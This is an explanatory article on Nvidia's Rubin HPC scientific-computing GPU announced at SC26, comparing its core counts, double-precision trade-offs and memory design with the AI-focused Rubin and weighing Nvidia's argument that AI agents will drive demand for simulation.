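# Nvidia's Rubin HPC and the split between AI chips and scientific-computing chips

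## What Nvidia announced at SC26

Rubin HPC is a processor for scientific simulation that the American chipmaker Nvidia announced on 16 November 2026 at SC26, a supercomputing conference in Chicago. HPC stands for high-performance computing, which means running large numerical calculations on supercomputers, mainly simulations such as climate models and virtual crash tests. Nvidia expects the chip to be available in 2028.

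Rubin HPC is a graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which means repeating the same short calculation for millions of pixels. A GPU therefore has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, while a central processing unit (CPU) has a few dozen larger ones that handle complicated programs better. Many simulations also repeat the same calculation, for example for each of the millions of grid cells that represent the air over a continent. The neural networks behind modern AI do too, which is why both supercomputers and AI data centres use GPUs.

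The name can be confusing because Nvidia's current flagship GPU, sold mainly for AI, is also called Rubin. Nvidia disclosed the full architecture of this standard Rubin, a chip with 336 billion transistors, in July 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*). Both GPUs belong to Vera Rubin, a platform of processors, connections and server racks that Nvidia designs to work together.

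Nvidia gave few technical details about the new chip. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) lists more than 50,000 CUDA cores, a new version of the NVLink interconnect and a feature called "sparse data acceleration". *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) gives the intended uses as climate, engineering, genomics and finance. Nvidia argues that AI agents will start far more simulations than people do, and that these simulations need a processor whose cores are not left idle while data arrives. For its competing chip, the Instinct MI430X, due in 2027, AMD instead prioritizes speed at high numerical precision.

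The 2028 date is a plan, and Nvidia has changed its plans for this family before. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports that when Nvidia presented Rubin HPC, it confirmed that it had cancelled Rubin CPX, another variant it had previously announced.

### Cores and number formats

Nvidia calls the general-purpose arithmetic units in its GPUs CUDA cores (CUDA is the company's programming system). They can add, multiply or compare numbers in whatever sequence a programmer writes. Tensor cores only multiply small matrices (grids of numbers), mostly at low precision. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, so AI models rely heavily on tensor cores. Much simulation code does not reduce to dense matrix multiplication, so it runs on the CUDA cores.

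Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits and carries about 16 decimal digits. It is standard in scientific simulation, where a program may take millions of steps and a small rounding error in an early step can grow. Low precision means formats of 16 bits or fewer, such as FP16, FP8 and FP4. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, too few to track the pressure in a combustion chamber, but AI models still work well with such coarse numbers. Low-precision arithmetic is also much faster, because the circuits are smaller and there are fewer bits to store and move.

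Manufacturers state chip speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. A "peak" figure is the theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each completes per clock cycle and by the clock rate. It assumes that no unit ever waits for data, and it depends on the number format. Nvidia credits the standard Rubin with 50 petaflops, or 50,000 TFLOPS, but at NVFP4, the company's own four-bit format, which is too imprecise for running a climate model.

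### What the core count suggests

TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) lists the standard Rubin with 28,672 CUDA cores in 224 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, which works out to 128 cores per block. Rubin HPC, with more than 50,000, has at least 74% more cores than the standard chip. If Nvidia keeps 128 cores per multiprocessor, Rubin HPC needs at least 391 multiprocessors (50,000 ÷ 128 = 390.6).

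It is not obvious where the extra multiprocessors would go. The standard Rubin has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, with 112 multiprocessors on each. According to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*, each die is already at the reticle limit, the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in a single exposure, so Nvidia cannot make the dies bigger. Three of these dies would hold 336 multiprocessors and 43,008 cores, which is too few. Four would hold 448 multiprocessors and 57,344 cores, enough to let Nvidia switch off about one multiprocessor in eight. Chipmakers normally do this because few large dies are free of defects.

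Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, also concludes that the count implies a four-die layout. This is the simplest reading, but it holds only if the dies stay roughly as they are. Nvidia could shrink or remove tensor cores to make room for CUDA cores, or move to a denser manufacturing process. Two dies with 196 multiprocessors each would then be enough.

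Nvidia has confirmed no layout. Its phrase is that the cores are "on a single GPU", which rules out very little, given that the company also counts the two-die Rubin as one GPU. TechSpot points out that the picture released with the announcement does not appear to show several dies, and that Nvidia has reportedly scaled back Rubin Ultra, the four-die GPU it once planned. A tensor-core count would help to separate the possibilities, but the coverage of the announcement has none for Rubin HPC. (Deutscher's figure of 898 tensor cores is for the standard Rubin and is a slip. The chip has 896, or four per multiprocessor.)

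### The NVL4 node

Laboratories buy such GPUs in nodes, complete server units that fit into a rack. The node for Rubin HPC is called NVL4. ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026) reports that it holds two "superchips", Nvidia's word for a module that joins its GPUs to its own CPU. Each superchip has one 88-core Vera CPU and two Rubin HPC GPUs with more than 100,000 CUDA cores in total. A node therefore has 176 CPU cores and more than 200,000 CUDA cores.

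Nvidia already lists a Vera Rubin NVL4 with the same arrangement, using four standard Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs, for a total of 114,688 CUDA cores. A laboratory that installs this version will therefore know the general layout of its successor, although Nvidia did not promise in the announcement that one could be swapped directly for the other.

### Getting data to the cores

The numbers a core works on usually come from HBM (high-bandwidth memory), the fast stacked memory beside the GPU. Its bandwidth is the rate at which data reaches the chip. The standard Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. At that rate, the GPU could read its entire memory in about 13 milliseconds.

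It reaches such speeds only when the data lie in long, orderly runs, which they often do not in scientific programs. Nvidia's sparse data acceleration addresses this problem. Deutscher explains sparse data as datasets with a large number of zeros, such as a telescope image that is mostly empty sky. Programmers usually save space by storing only the non-zero values and the position of each. But values that a calculation needs together may then be far apart in memory, and the GPU's cores wait while it collects them from scattered addresses.

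Peddie describes the feature more broadly, as hardware that speeds access to scattered data, and that is probably the better description. TechSpot's list of the routines that Nvidia wants to accelerate includes several that need not involve zeros at all:

- sparse matrix operations, which work on grids of numbers that are mostly zero;
- stencil computations, which update each point of a grid from the values of its neighbours;
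- sorting; and
- reductions, which collapse a long list into a single result such as a sum or a maximum.

All of these fetch a lot of data and do relatively little arithmetic on it. It is still unclear how the hardware speeds them up, because the published accounts describe only the feature's purpose.

A large simulation also spreads over many GPUs, each handling one region of the grid, and GPUs with adjacent regions must exchange the values along their shared borders at every step. NVLink is Nvidia's connection for this traffic. Rubin HPC will use the seventh generation of NVLink. Nvidia hasn't given its speed, so reporters have cited the sixth generation's instead, but their figures differ. Deutscher gives 3.6 terabits per second for each GPU, while TechSpot gives 3.6 terabytes per second, which is eight times as much.

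TechSpot has the unit right. Nvidia specifies 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU and 260 terabytes per second for a rack of 72 GPUs, and 72 × 3.6 is about 260. It is less clear whether *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) is wrong to give 3 terabytes per second for the sixth generation. ServerNews describes 3.6 terabytes per second as the speed originally planned for that generation, which suggests that Nvidia may have since lowered it. ServerNews also gives 3.6 terabytes per second for the seventh generation, but it bases this on earlier reports, not on anything Nvidia said at SC26.

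### Software for the years before 2028

Besides a chip that is two years away, Nvidia announced over half a dozen software tools for scientists at SC26, by Deutscher's count. Several are additions to CUDA-X, Nvidia's collection of ready-made routines for its GPUs. cuPhoton.xBeam analyses data from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of observatories that studies black holes. Nvidia says the tool does in eight minutes what used to take a month. That would be a speed-up of roughly 5,000 times, but a comparison with "historical" practice mixes gains from better software with gains from newer machines. cuSpa, whose source code Nvidia is releasing, helps biologists study the structure of cells and how they interact.

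The company also introduced Nemotron for Science, a 124-billion-parameter language model that comes with workflows for adapting it to a research field. Like Rubin HPC, the libraries and the model fit a plan in which an AI agent proposes what to test and a GPU runs the simulation.

### What Nvidia has not disclosed

For anyone planning a supercomputer, the missing figures matter more than the published ones. Peddie lists memory, FP64, power and pricing as undisclosed, and TechSpot adds the bandwidth of the new NVLink. The gaps are plain beside the standard Rubin:

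| | Standard Rubin (2026) | Rubin HPC (2028) |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 28,672 | More than 50,000 |
| Dies | Two | Not confirmed |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | Not disclosed |
| HBM bandwidth | 22 TB/s | Not disclosed |
| NVLink | Sixth generation, 3.6 TB/s per GPU in Nvidia's specification | Seventh generation, speed not disclosed |
| FP64 | Native | Speed not disclosed |

Nvidia published one performance claim. In a post on X, which Lilly reproduces, the company promised "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell", the generation before Rubin. The post doesn't specify a program, a number format or a particular Blackwell product. The claim is of little use to a buyer, because a threefold gain in sorting would matter to quite different laboratories than a threefold gain in FP64 arithmetic.

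Nvidia gave no memory bandwidth figure for Rubin HPC, an awkward omission for a chip whose selling point is the supply of data. The standard Rubin has 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 28,672 cores, or about 770 megabytes per second for each core. Rubin HPC would need more than 38 terabytes per second to match that. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the chip has eight sites for HBM, but capacity and speed also depend on which memory Nvidia fits there.

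AMD's rival chip draws particular attention to the FP64 figure. As recently as June 2026, Nvidia (2026) advertised the "native double-precision (FP64) performance" of the standard Vera Rubin platform in a press release for another supercomputing conference. Native FP64 runs on circuits built for double precision, whereas emulation uses software to assemble a double-precision result from many low-precision operations. ServerNews observes that Nvidia has lately relied on emulation while making little progress in native FP64. TechSpot notes that the company did not say whether Rubin HPC gives more of its silicon to native FP64. This omission does not show that the chip will be slow at double precision, since a company may well withhold specifications two years before a launch.

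Readers can't calculate the native double-precision peak from the core count either. Nvidia counts only 32-bit arithmetic units as CUDA cores, and double precision uses separate units, which are usually fewer. Suppose that 50,000 cores each complete two operations per cycle at an illustrative clock rate of 2 gigahertz. Their 32-bit peak is 200 TFLOPS. The native double-precision peak would be 100 TFLOPS with one FP64 unit for every two CUDA cores, but only about 3 TFLOPS with one for every 64.

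## Why AI and simulation pull chip design apart

Nvidia chooses how many double-precision (FP64) units to put on each GPU, and it has changed its approach more than once. Up to 2022, each new flagship was faster than the last at both double precision and AI. Since then, hardware for the two has competed for space on the chip.

### One chip for two markets

Simulation and AI both run well on GPUs, so a laboratory could buy the same processor as an AI company and program it with the same tools, while sales to the much larger AI market paid for most of the development.

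The tensor core shows how well one chip could serve both AI and simulation. Nvidia introduced it for neural networks in the V100 GPU of 2017, where it handled only FP16. In the A100 of 2020 it handled seven formats, including FP64, according to slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility near Chicago (ALCF, 2021). In the same slides, nine simulation programs, from molecular dynamics to geoscience, ran 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast on the A100 as on the V100. Nvidia marketed the A100 as a single platform for AI and HPC. For the H100 in 2022, it advertised triple the FP64 speed in the tensor cores alongside new AI features.

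This suited buyers, most of whom wanted both HPC and AI. Intersect360 Research's *Precision at Scale* (2025), a white paper sponsored by AMD, includes a survey of companies other than the giant cloud providers. Of the 393 that had a budget for HPC or AI, 338 (86%) had one for both, and only 15 had one for HPC alone.

The drawbacks of this arrangement grew as AI moved to lower and lower precision. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) notes that lower precision saves energy as well as time. Nvidia's four-bit NVFP4 format divides values into blocks of 16 and stores a shared scale factor for each block, so the four bits only need to describe each value relative to that scale. Nvidia says NVFP4 often loses less than about 1% accuracy compared with FP8, and that its memory footprint is about 1.8 times smaller.

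A company that runs its models in low-precision formats gets no benefit from the FP64 circuits it has paid for. The dies in Nvidia's flagship GPUs are already as large as chipmaking machines can print, so those circuits take up room that could hold more low-precision units.

### What double precision costs in silicon

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a significand that holds the digits. To multiply two of them, the hardware adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. Multiplying the significands takes more circuitry because it works much like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other and the results are added up. Two significands of *n* bits give *n* × *n* one-bit products, and each needs its own logic gate and its own place in the addition. The area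 of a multiplier therefore grows roughly with the square of the significand's width.

| Format | Total bits | Significand bits | Square | Relative to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 53 | 2,809 | 702 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 121 | 30 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

(The widths include a leading 1 that these formats imply but do not store. E4M3 is the variant of FP8 with four exponent bits and three stored significand bits.)

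By this estimate, one FP64 multiplier takes up as much silicon as 23 FP16 multipliers or about 700 FP4 multipliers, although an FP64 number is only 16 times as long as an FP4 number.

That overstates the difference for a whole chip, because multipliers are only one part of it. Tensor cores usually add products in a wider format than they multiply in (the V100 multiplied in FP16 and added in FP32), so a small multiplier still feeds a fairly large adder. Registers and wiring grow in proportion to the number of bits, not to its square, and the circuits that schedule instructions hardly grow. Designers can also build a wide multiplier out of narrow ones and let the pieces work separately, so the same area serves both kinds of customer.

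Nvidia's published speeds partly fit this estimate. The A100's tensor cores are 16 times as fast at FP16 as at FP64, not far from the estimated 23. But the H100 is only twice as fast at FP8 as at FP16, while the same method would predict nearly eight times. A factor of two would make sense if the bottleneck is delivering bits to the multipliers, since two FP8 values fit in the space of one FP16 value. The estimate explains why FP64 takes so much chip area, but not how much of a die Nvidia saves by leaving it out.

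### Why simulations need the extra digits

A computer must round almost every result to fit the format, and over many steps even tiny errors can add up.

Suppose a program models a tank of water at 20 degrees that warms by 0.00001 degrees per step. After a million steps, the water should be at 30 degrees. In FP32, or single precision, which carries about seven decimal digits, the numbers the computer can store near 20 are about 0.0000019 apart. Each step is 5.24 times that spacing, and the computer rounds it down to 5. Repeated a million times, this error leaves the tank at 29.54 degrees. In FP16 the spacing is 0.016, so every step rounds to zero and the tank stays at 20 degrees. In FP64 the final error is below two billionths of a degree.

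A single subtraction can make rounding error large relative to the result. Air accelerates according to the difference in pressure between neighbouring regions, which may be very small compared with the pressures themselves. For example, two grid cells at 100,000.012 and 100,000.001 pascals differ by 0.011. FP32 stores them as 100,000.015625 and 100,000. Both values are accurate to seven digits, but their difference is 0.015625, which is 42% too large. The subtraction cancels the leading digits, so rounding error makes up a large part of the result. With FP64, the same subtraction is accurate to about one part in a billion.

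People who run large simulations say that such problems are the norm. Scott Atchley, a chief technology officer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Intersect360 Research that more than 99% of the applications there need more than 32-bit precision to get a correct answer. Bronis de Supinski, who holds a similar post at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that its workload consists almost entirely of programs that need 64 bits. AMD, which sells GPUs to both laboratories, paid for the Intersect360 paper, so the choice of sources is hardly neutral, although both were describing their own workloads.

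A program may need FP64 for only some of its calculations. Atchley also mentioned an application that ran 10% faster when it stopped converting some FP32 data to FP64 unnecessarily. He called for research into tools that would help programmers find such cases. Today programmers must work out for themselves which numbers can safely use a shorter format, and many reasonably choose FP64 throughout.

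### The record from A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's specifications show how it has divided its silicon. Native vector FP64 runs on general-purpose units and any simulation code can use it, while native matrix FP64 runs on tensor cores and helps only with matrix multiplication. The table gives peak speeds per GPU in TFLOPS, with AI speed at the lowest-precision floating-point format each chip supports.

| GPU | FP64 vector | FP64 matrix | Lowest-precision AI | AI speed ÷ best native FP64 |
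|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 (FP16) | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 34 | 67 | 1,979 (FP8) | 30 |
| B200 (2024) | 37 | 37 | 9,000 (FP4) | 243 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 13,500 (FP4) | 10,800 |
| Standard Rubin (2026) | 33 | None listed | 35,000 (NVFP4) | 1,061 |

All of the AI figures are "dense". Nvidia often advertises higher "sparse" figures, which apply when two of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. The 50 petaflops it quotes for the standard Rubin is a sparse figure. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists only the sparse FP8 speed of 3,958 TFLOPS, and the dense speed is half that. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia publishes totals for a board of eight GPUs, so the figures above are an eighth of those totals. It lists both kinds of FP64 on one line.

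From the A100 to the H100, native FP64 speed rose by a factor of about 3.5 and AI speed by a factor of six. The two diverged with the B200. Its AI speed was 4.5 times higher than the H100's and its vector FP64 was slightly faster, but matrix FP64 speed fell by almost half.

Nvidia cut native FP64 speed on the B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, to about a thirtieth of the B200's. The B300's FP64 vector speed is roughly an eighth of that of the A100, a chip five years older. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware, describes the B300 as having "essentially no FP64 performance". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives slightly different speeds, 40 TFLOPS for the B200 and 1.39 TFLOPS for the B300, but a similar cut.

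The two Blackwell chips allow an unusually direct comparison because both have 208 billion transistors on two dies and are made with the same process. According to Nvidia, dense NVFP4 speed rose from 10 to 15 petaflops, and the units that calculate exponentials, which AI models use heavily when they process long texts, became about twice as fast. (Both petaflop figures are higher than those in the table because Nvidia's speeds vary with the system around the GPU.) Nvidia's article omits FP64 from its table comparing the chips.

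The reduction in FP64 circuits may not fully explain the B300's gain in FP4 speed. Nvidia also cut the chip's 8-bit integer speed by a factor of more than 20 and raised its maximum power from 1,200 to 1,400 watts, and both changes could have contributed. Still, Nvidia clearly prioritized AI in deciding how to use a fixed number of transistors.

Scientific customers noticed, and Nvidia responded. Dion Harris, one of its HPC directors, told the trade publication HPCwire that the company was "definitely looking to bring some additional" FP64 capability to future architectures, according to HSSL's *NVIDIA reaffirms commitment to FP64 as future GPUs target stronger HPC performance*. The standard Rubin followed with 33 TFLOPS of native FP64, about 26 times the B300's FP64 speed. Schilling (2026) also reported in *Blackwell-Hardware in der Auslieferung* that Rubin had higher FP64 performance again.

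The standard Rubin is faster than the B300 in vector FP64, but it is still about 11% slower than the B200 and only level with the four-year-older H100. Its AI speed, by contrast, is almost 18 times the H100's. In native matrix FP64, Rubin has fallen well behind the H100. Lockwood lists no native matrix speed for Rubin, only 200 TFLOPS for emulated matrix multiplication. Mistaking that figure for native speed would make Rubin seem three times as fast as the H100 at matrix FP64.

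The loss of fast matrix FP64 matters for High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the dense FP64 benchmark that ranks the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Lockwood finds that systems with H100-generation GPUs achieve 55 to 59 TFLOPS per GPU on HPL, more than their vector units alone could deliver. If the standard Rubin's full native FP64 speed is 33 TFLOPS, the chip cannot match this result without emulation.

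Other simulations may do better, because they depend more on memory than on peak arithmetic, and the standard Rubin's memory is far ahead of the H100's. Nvidia still claims a smaller gain for simulation than for AI. It says its NVL4 node with standard Rubin GPUs delivers up to four times the performance of Grace Hopper, its H100-generation combination of CPU and GPU, in scientific simulation, compared with up to six times for training scientific AI models and up to eight times for running them.

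(The same Nvidia page lists lower bandwidths for the GPU in a 72-GPU rack than Nvidia gives elsewhere: 19.2 terabytes per second for memory instead of 22, and 3 for NVLink instead of 3.6. This suggests that the lower NVLink figure in some reports on Rubin HPC was not a mistake. The FP64 speed is 33 TFLOPS in both places.)

### Two GPUs on one platform

On 22 June 2026, five months before it announced Rubin HPC, Nvidia was still promoting one chip for both AI and simulation. At a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, it presented Vera Rubin as a "single platform" on which researchers could run traditional numerical solvers, train and use AI models, and analyse data from instruments as it arrives. It stressed native FP64 for simulations that need the highest accuracy. The AI models would include surrogate models, which learn to approximate a simulation's results with a fraction of the computation.

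Nvidia advertised more than 7 exaflops of AI performance and 5 petaflops of native FP64 for a rack of up to 144 GPUs. These figures match the standard Rubin's specifications, since 144 × 50 petaflops is 7.2 exaflops and 144 × 33 teraflops is 4.75 petaflops, which Nvidia evidently rounded up. The AI figure is therefore a sparse four-bit speed, about 1,400 times the 64-bit speed. The rack is a very large machine for AI and a moderately large one for simulation.

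Nvidia's engineering priorities for the chip also favor AI. Peddie's *Rubin makes inference a rack probem* describes a GPU designed around inference, the running of trained AI models. Nvidia doubled the work each tensor core does per clock cycle and again sped up the calculation of exponentials so that it would not slow the tensor cores down.

Rubin HPC marks a split between AI chips and scientific chips in one respect, which is that Nvidia now plans a separate GPU that it describes mainly as a chip for simulation and data analysis. It did not do this in the years of the A100 and H100. AMD has made a similar division, with one accelerator for HPC and another for AI.

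In other respects, "split" is too strong a word. Peddie and TechSpot both describe Rubin HPC as an addition to the Vera Rubin platform, where it will share the Vera CPU and Nvidia's software with the standard chip. Nvidia is also keeping the standard Rubin available for science. Several national laboratories and research centres have chosen it for their next supercomputers, and Nvidia expects manufacturers to offer NVL4 systems in the last quarter of 2026. The B200 and B300 differ more in FP64 performance than any two Rubin chips are known to, and Nvidia sells both side by side under the Blackwell name.

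How specialised Rubin HPC will be also depends on what Nvidia gives up to make room for the additional CUDA cores. If it has far fewer tensor cores than the standard Rubin, few AI companies would want it. If it keeps them all, it will be a larger general-purpose GPU marketed for science, and AI companies might buy it too.

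## Nvidia's case: agents will need more simulation, on a balanced chip

Nvidia's case for Rubin HPC is that AI agents will run more simulations and that existing GPUs are poorly suited to the work.

### From more agents to more simulations

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program, and use the results to decide what to do next. According to TechSpot, Nvidia argues that agents will help research teams consider many more candidate materials, molecules or designs than people can manage alone. The teams still have to test each candidate in simulation before committing to a physical experiment or prototype, so more agents mean more simulations and therefore more demand for GPUs.

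The argument relies on simulations usually being cheaper than experiments. A crash test destroys a prototype car, and a chemist may spend weeks on a new compound that turns out to be useless. Teams therefore use simulation to discard most candidates early. If agents make candidates almost free to produce, teams will have many more to screen this way.

Something similar has already happened in materials research. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used neural networks to find 2.2 million crystal structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials. They checked the networks' candidates with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's energy. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures by the time the paper came out. Nobody could make and test two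 million crystals, so nearly all the checking has to be done on computers.

Nvidia also argues that agents benefit more from fast simulations. "For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery," said Ian Buck, the company's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing. An agent uses the result of one simulation to choose the next, so a slow simulation delays every later step.

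Suppose a simulation takes 24 hours. An engineer then needs two days to interpret the result and set up the next run, while an agent needs ten minutes. If a new GPU makes the simulation three times as fast, the engineer's cycle shortens from 72 hours to 56, which allows 29% more tests in the same time. The agent's cycle shortens from 24 hours and 10 minutes to 8 hours and 10 minutes, which allows almost three times as many. A faster chip would therefore be more useful to a laboratory that uses agents, even if the agents had no more ideas than its staff. The advantage is smaller when an agent can explore many ideas in parallel, because more of the slower GPUs would then do just as well.

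Some laboratories are already planning for agents. Nvidia says Veritas, a new system for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is designed for agents to advance scientific discovery. But Veritas will use standard Rubin GPUs and have separate sections with only Vera CPUs. Los Alamos evidently takes agent-driven research seriously and does not think it has to wait for Rubin HPC to start.

### Why the cores wait

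More demand for simulation would be a reason to buy any fast GPU, including AMD's. To justify a new design, Nvidia needs to show that existing GPUs are poorly suited to the work.

According to TechSpot, Nvidia claims that programs for climate modelling, engineering, genomics and financial risk mostly work the same way. They repeatedly fetch a few values from different places in a very large dataset and do a calculation with them. The cores are often idle while they wait for the next values.

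Scattered values are slow to fetch partly because memory delivers data in blocks. Nvidia's GPUs read at least 32 bytes at a time, and an FP64 number takes up only eight, so a program that needs one number from each block wastes at least three quarters of the data it receives. Often the program must also look up a value's location before fetching it, which adds a second wait. A GPU normally hides such delays by switching to other work. But each multiprocessor can have only a limited number of memory requests under way, and once all of its tasks are waiting, its cores are idle.

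Nvidia says Rubin HPC has a "balanced design", in which data movement scales with compute. Adding cores alone would do little for programs of this kind. A chip with 74% more cores than the standard Rubin but the same memory would deliver about 43% less data to each core.

Balance in this sense is a fairly modest goal, however. Suppose a program leaves the standard Rubin's cores idle half the time. A chip with 74% more cores and 74% more bandwidth would run the program up to 74% faster, but its cores would still be idle half the time. To reduce the idle time, Nvidia must either increase bandwidth by a larger percentage than the number of cores or make the chip waste less of its bandwidth.

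Sparse data acceleration appears to be meant to reduce waste. Nvidia says it keeps the cores supplied with data, and it could plausibly do so by gathering scattered values into orderly blocks before they reach the cores. Nvidia has not explained how it works or given a figure for memory bandwidth, so nobody outside the company can check how balanced the chip will be.

### The routines Nvidia wants to speed up

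Sparse matrix operations, stencils, sorting and reductions are common in both science and commercial data analysis, so Nvidia is pitching the chip to many industries as well as laboratories.

Engineers use sparse matrices to calculate, for example, how a bridge bends under a load. They divide the bridge into small elements, and each row of the matrix describes how one point affects the others. A point directly affects only its neighbours, so almost every entry is zero. For a million points with one unknown each, a full FP64 matrix would take up 8 terabytes, far more than a GPU can hold. If each row has 27 non-zero entries and the program stores only those entries, each with a four-byte position, the matrix shrinks to 324 megabytes. But the program must then read each position and fetch the value that position points to.

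Weather models rely on stencils, which update a value in one grid cell, such as temperature, by reading the values in the cells around it. Cells that touch in the atmosphere may be far apart in memory. In a grid of 1,000 cells in each direction, stored row by row in FP64, the next cell along the row is 8 bytes away, the neighbour in the next row is 8,000 bytes away, and the neighbour in the layer above is 8 million bytes away.

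Sorting is important in genomics. A sequencing machine typically reads DNA as millions of short fragments in no particular order, and software sorts them by their position in the genome before it looks for mutations. The sorting takes a lot of comparing and moving data but hardly any arithmetic.

Reductions often come at the end of a calculation. A bank that has simulated its portfolio under a million market scenarios may average the losses, and a physicist may add up the energy of every particle to check that the total has not drifted. Both reductions need roughly one addition per number read, so memory speed matters much more than core speed.

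### Materials and molecules may need something else

Many simulations do not follow this pattern, as Nvidia has pointed out. On 13 November 2026, three days before announcing Rubin HPC, Nvidia used its technical blog to introduce new FP64 algorithms for cuBLAS, its library for dense matrix arithmetic. According to the post, many simulations "from molecular chemistry to materials science" spend most of their time on dense calculations at high precision.

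A dense matrix has few zeros. Its values are stored in order, and a GPU multiplying matrices can use each value many times after fetching it. A program that mostly does such multiplications gains little from faster access to scattered data. It needs fast double-precision arithmetic, and Nvidia has withheld the double-precision speed of Rubin HPC.

This is awkward for Nvidia's case, because materials and molecules are two of the three things it expects agents to propose. Its argument that agents will need more simulation relies heavily on chemistry and materials science, but its argument for a balanced chip relies on climate, engineering, genomics and finance. Engineering is the one field that clearly supports both. An agent can propose thousands of car bodies or turbine blades, and the programs that test them work largely with sparse matrices and stencils.

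Chemistry programs also differ in the kinds of computation they do. Quantum-mechanical calculations of a molecule's electrons often use large dense matrices. Programs that simulate how a protein's atoms move spend much of their time calculating forces between nearby atoms, and because the atoms keep moving, their data easily become scattered in memory. A drug company might run both kinds of program on the same candidate drug. Nvidia's argument is therefore more convincing for some laboratories than for others, and each would have to measure its own programs to know whether it applies.

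### What CUDA-X is for

Most scientists use ready-made sorting and matrix routines from libraries such as those in CUDA-X instead of writing their own. ServerNews reports that Nvidia presents CUDA-X as a large and growing set of optimized algorithms that agents can use, including those most in demand for simulation and analytics. Nvidia says these algorithms, combined with Rubin HPC, will let agents reach well-founded conclusions as quickly as possible.

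Libraries are also the easiest way to bring a new hardware feature to existing programs. When a program calls a library to multiply a sparse matrix, the library runs a version of the routine suited to the GPU. If Nvidia updates its libraries to use sparse data acceleration, the program could run faster without any changes, and neither the scientist nor the agent would need to know how the feature works. Laboratories that have written their own routines over several decades may have to revise them to use the feature.

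Nvidia has spent much of 2026 adapting this software for agents. Nvidia's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* describes tools the company introduced at the ISC conference in Hamburg, including the ALCHEMI microservices, which are small packaged programs that other software, such as an agent, can call to do a particular job. Nvidia says the new tools turn work that once took hours or days into real-time processing, but the comparison is with CPUs, not AMD's GPUs.

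In July, Nvidia (2026) added updated CUDA-X libraries and a redesigned version of PhysicsNeMo, its software for AI models of physical systems, to its Agent Toolkit. Nvidia wants developers to use the toolkit to build "autonomous AI engineers" with access to conventional solvers, AI models of physics and quantum chemistry tools. It lists the engineering software companies Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys among those using its technology.

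The software gives Nvidia a commercial advantage because the CUDA-X libraries are built for Nvidia's GPUs. A laboratory whose agents have learned to work with these libraries would have to replace or adapt some of its tools before switching to AMD, so it has a reason to stay with Nvidia even if AMD's chip is faster for some of its work.

### Limits on the demand for simulation

Nvidia's prediction of more demand for simulation is strongest in fields where computers can do much of the testing, such as research on crystal structures. If AI makes ideas easy to generate in those fields and experiments stay expensive, simulation is the obvious way to choose between the ideas.

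In many other fields, testing a hypothesis requires a telescope, a cell culture or a group of patients, and a faster GPU does not shorten the wait. Agents could create a large backlog of untested ideas in these fields but hardly any additional simulations.

A backlog of untested hypotheses also does not mean that anyone will pay for more simulation. Laboratories may lack the money to test them, and agents do not increase their budgets. Companies that can sell what they discover, such as drug makers and car manufacturers, are more likely to pay for the additional simulations than a university department with a fixed allocation on a shared supercomputer.

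The pace of experiments also limits how much simulation is useful. If a laboratory can make only 50 new materials a year, simulating a million candidates instead of 100,000 may give it a slightly better list of 50, but at some point the improvement is no longer worth the electricity.

### Could AI replace the simulations?

The most serious objection to Nvidia's argument is that agents may not need to run full simulations, because surrogate models can often approximate the results in a small fraction of the time.

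Weather forecasting shows how large the savings can be. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put an AI model called AIFS into regular service. The centre said AIFS used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its physics-based model and was up to 20% better on some measures. If agents could save this much energy by replacing conventional simulations in every field, the number of agents could grow a hundredfold and testing would still use less energy.

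Nvidia itself promotes such models. At SC25, the 2025 supercomputing conference, it launched Apollo, a family of open AI models for scientific computing, according to ITPro's *Nvidia just announced new supercomputers and an open AI model family* (2025). Its PhysicsNeMo software helps developers train their own. So Nvidia is telling customers that agents will need far more simulation while giving them tools to avoid some of it.

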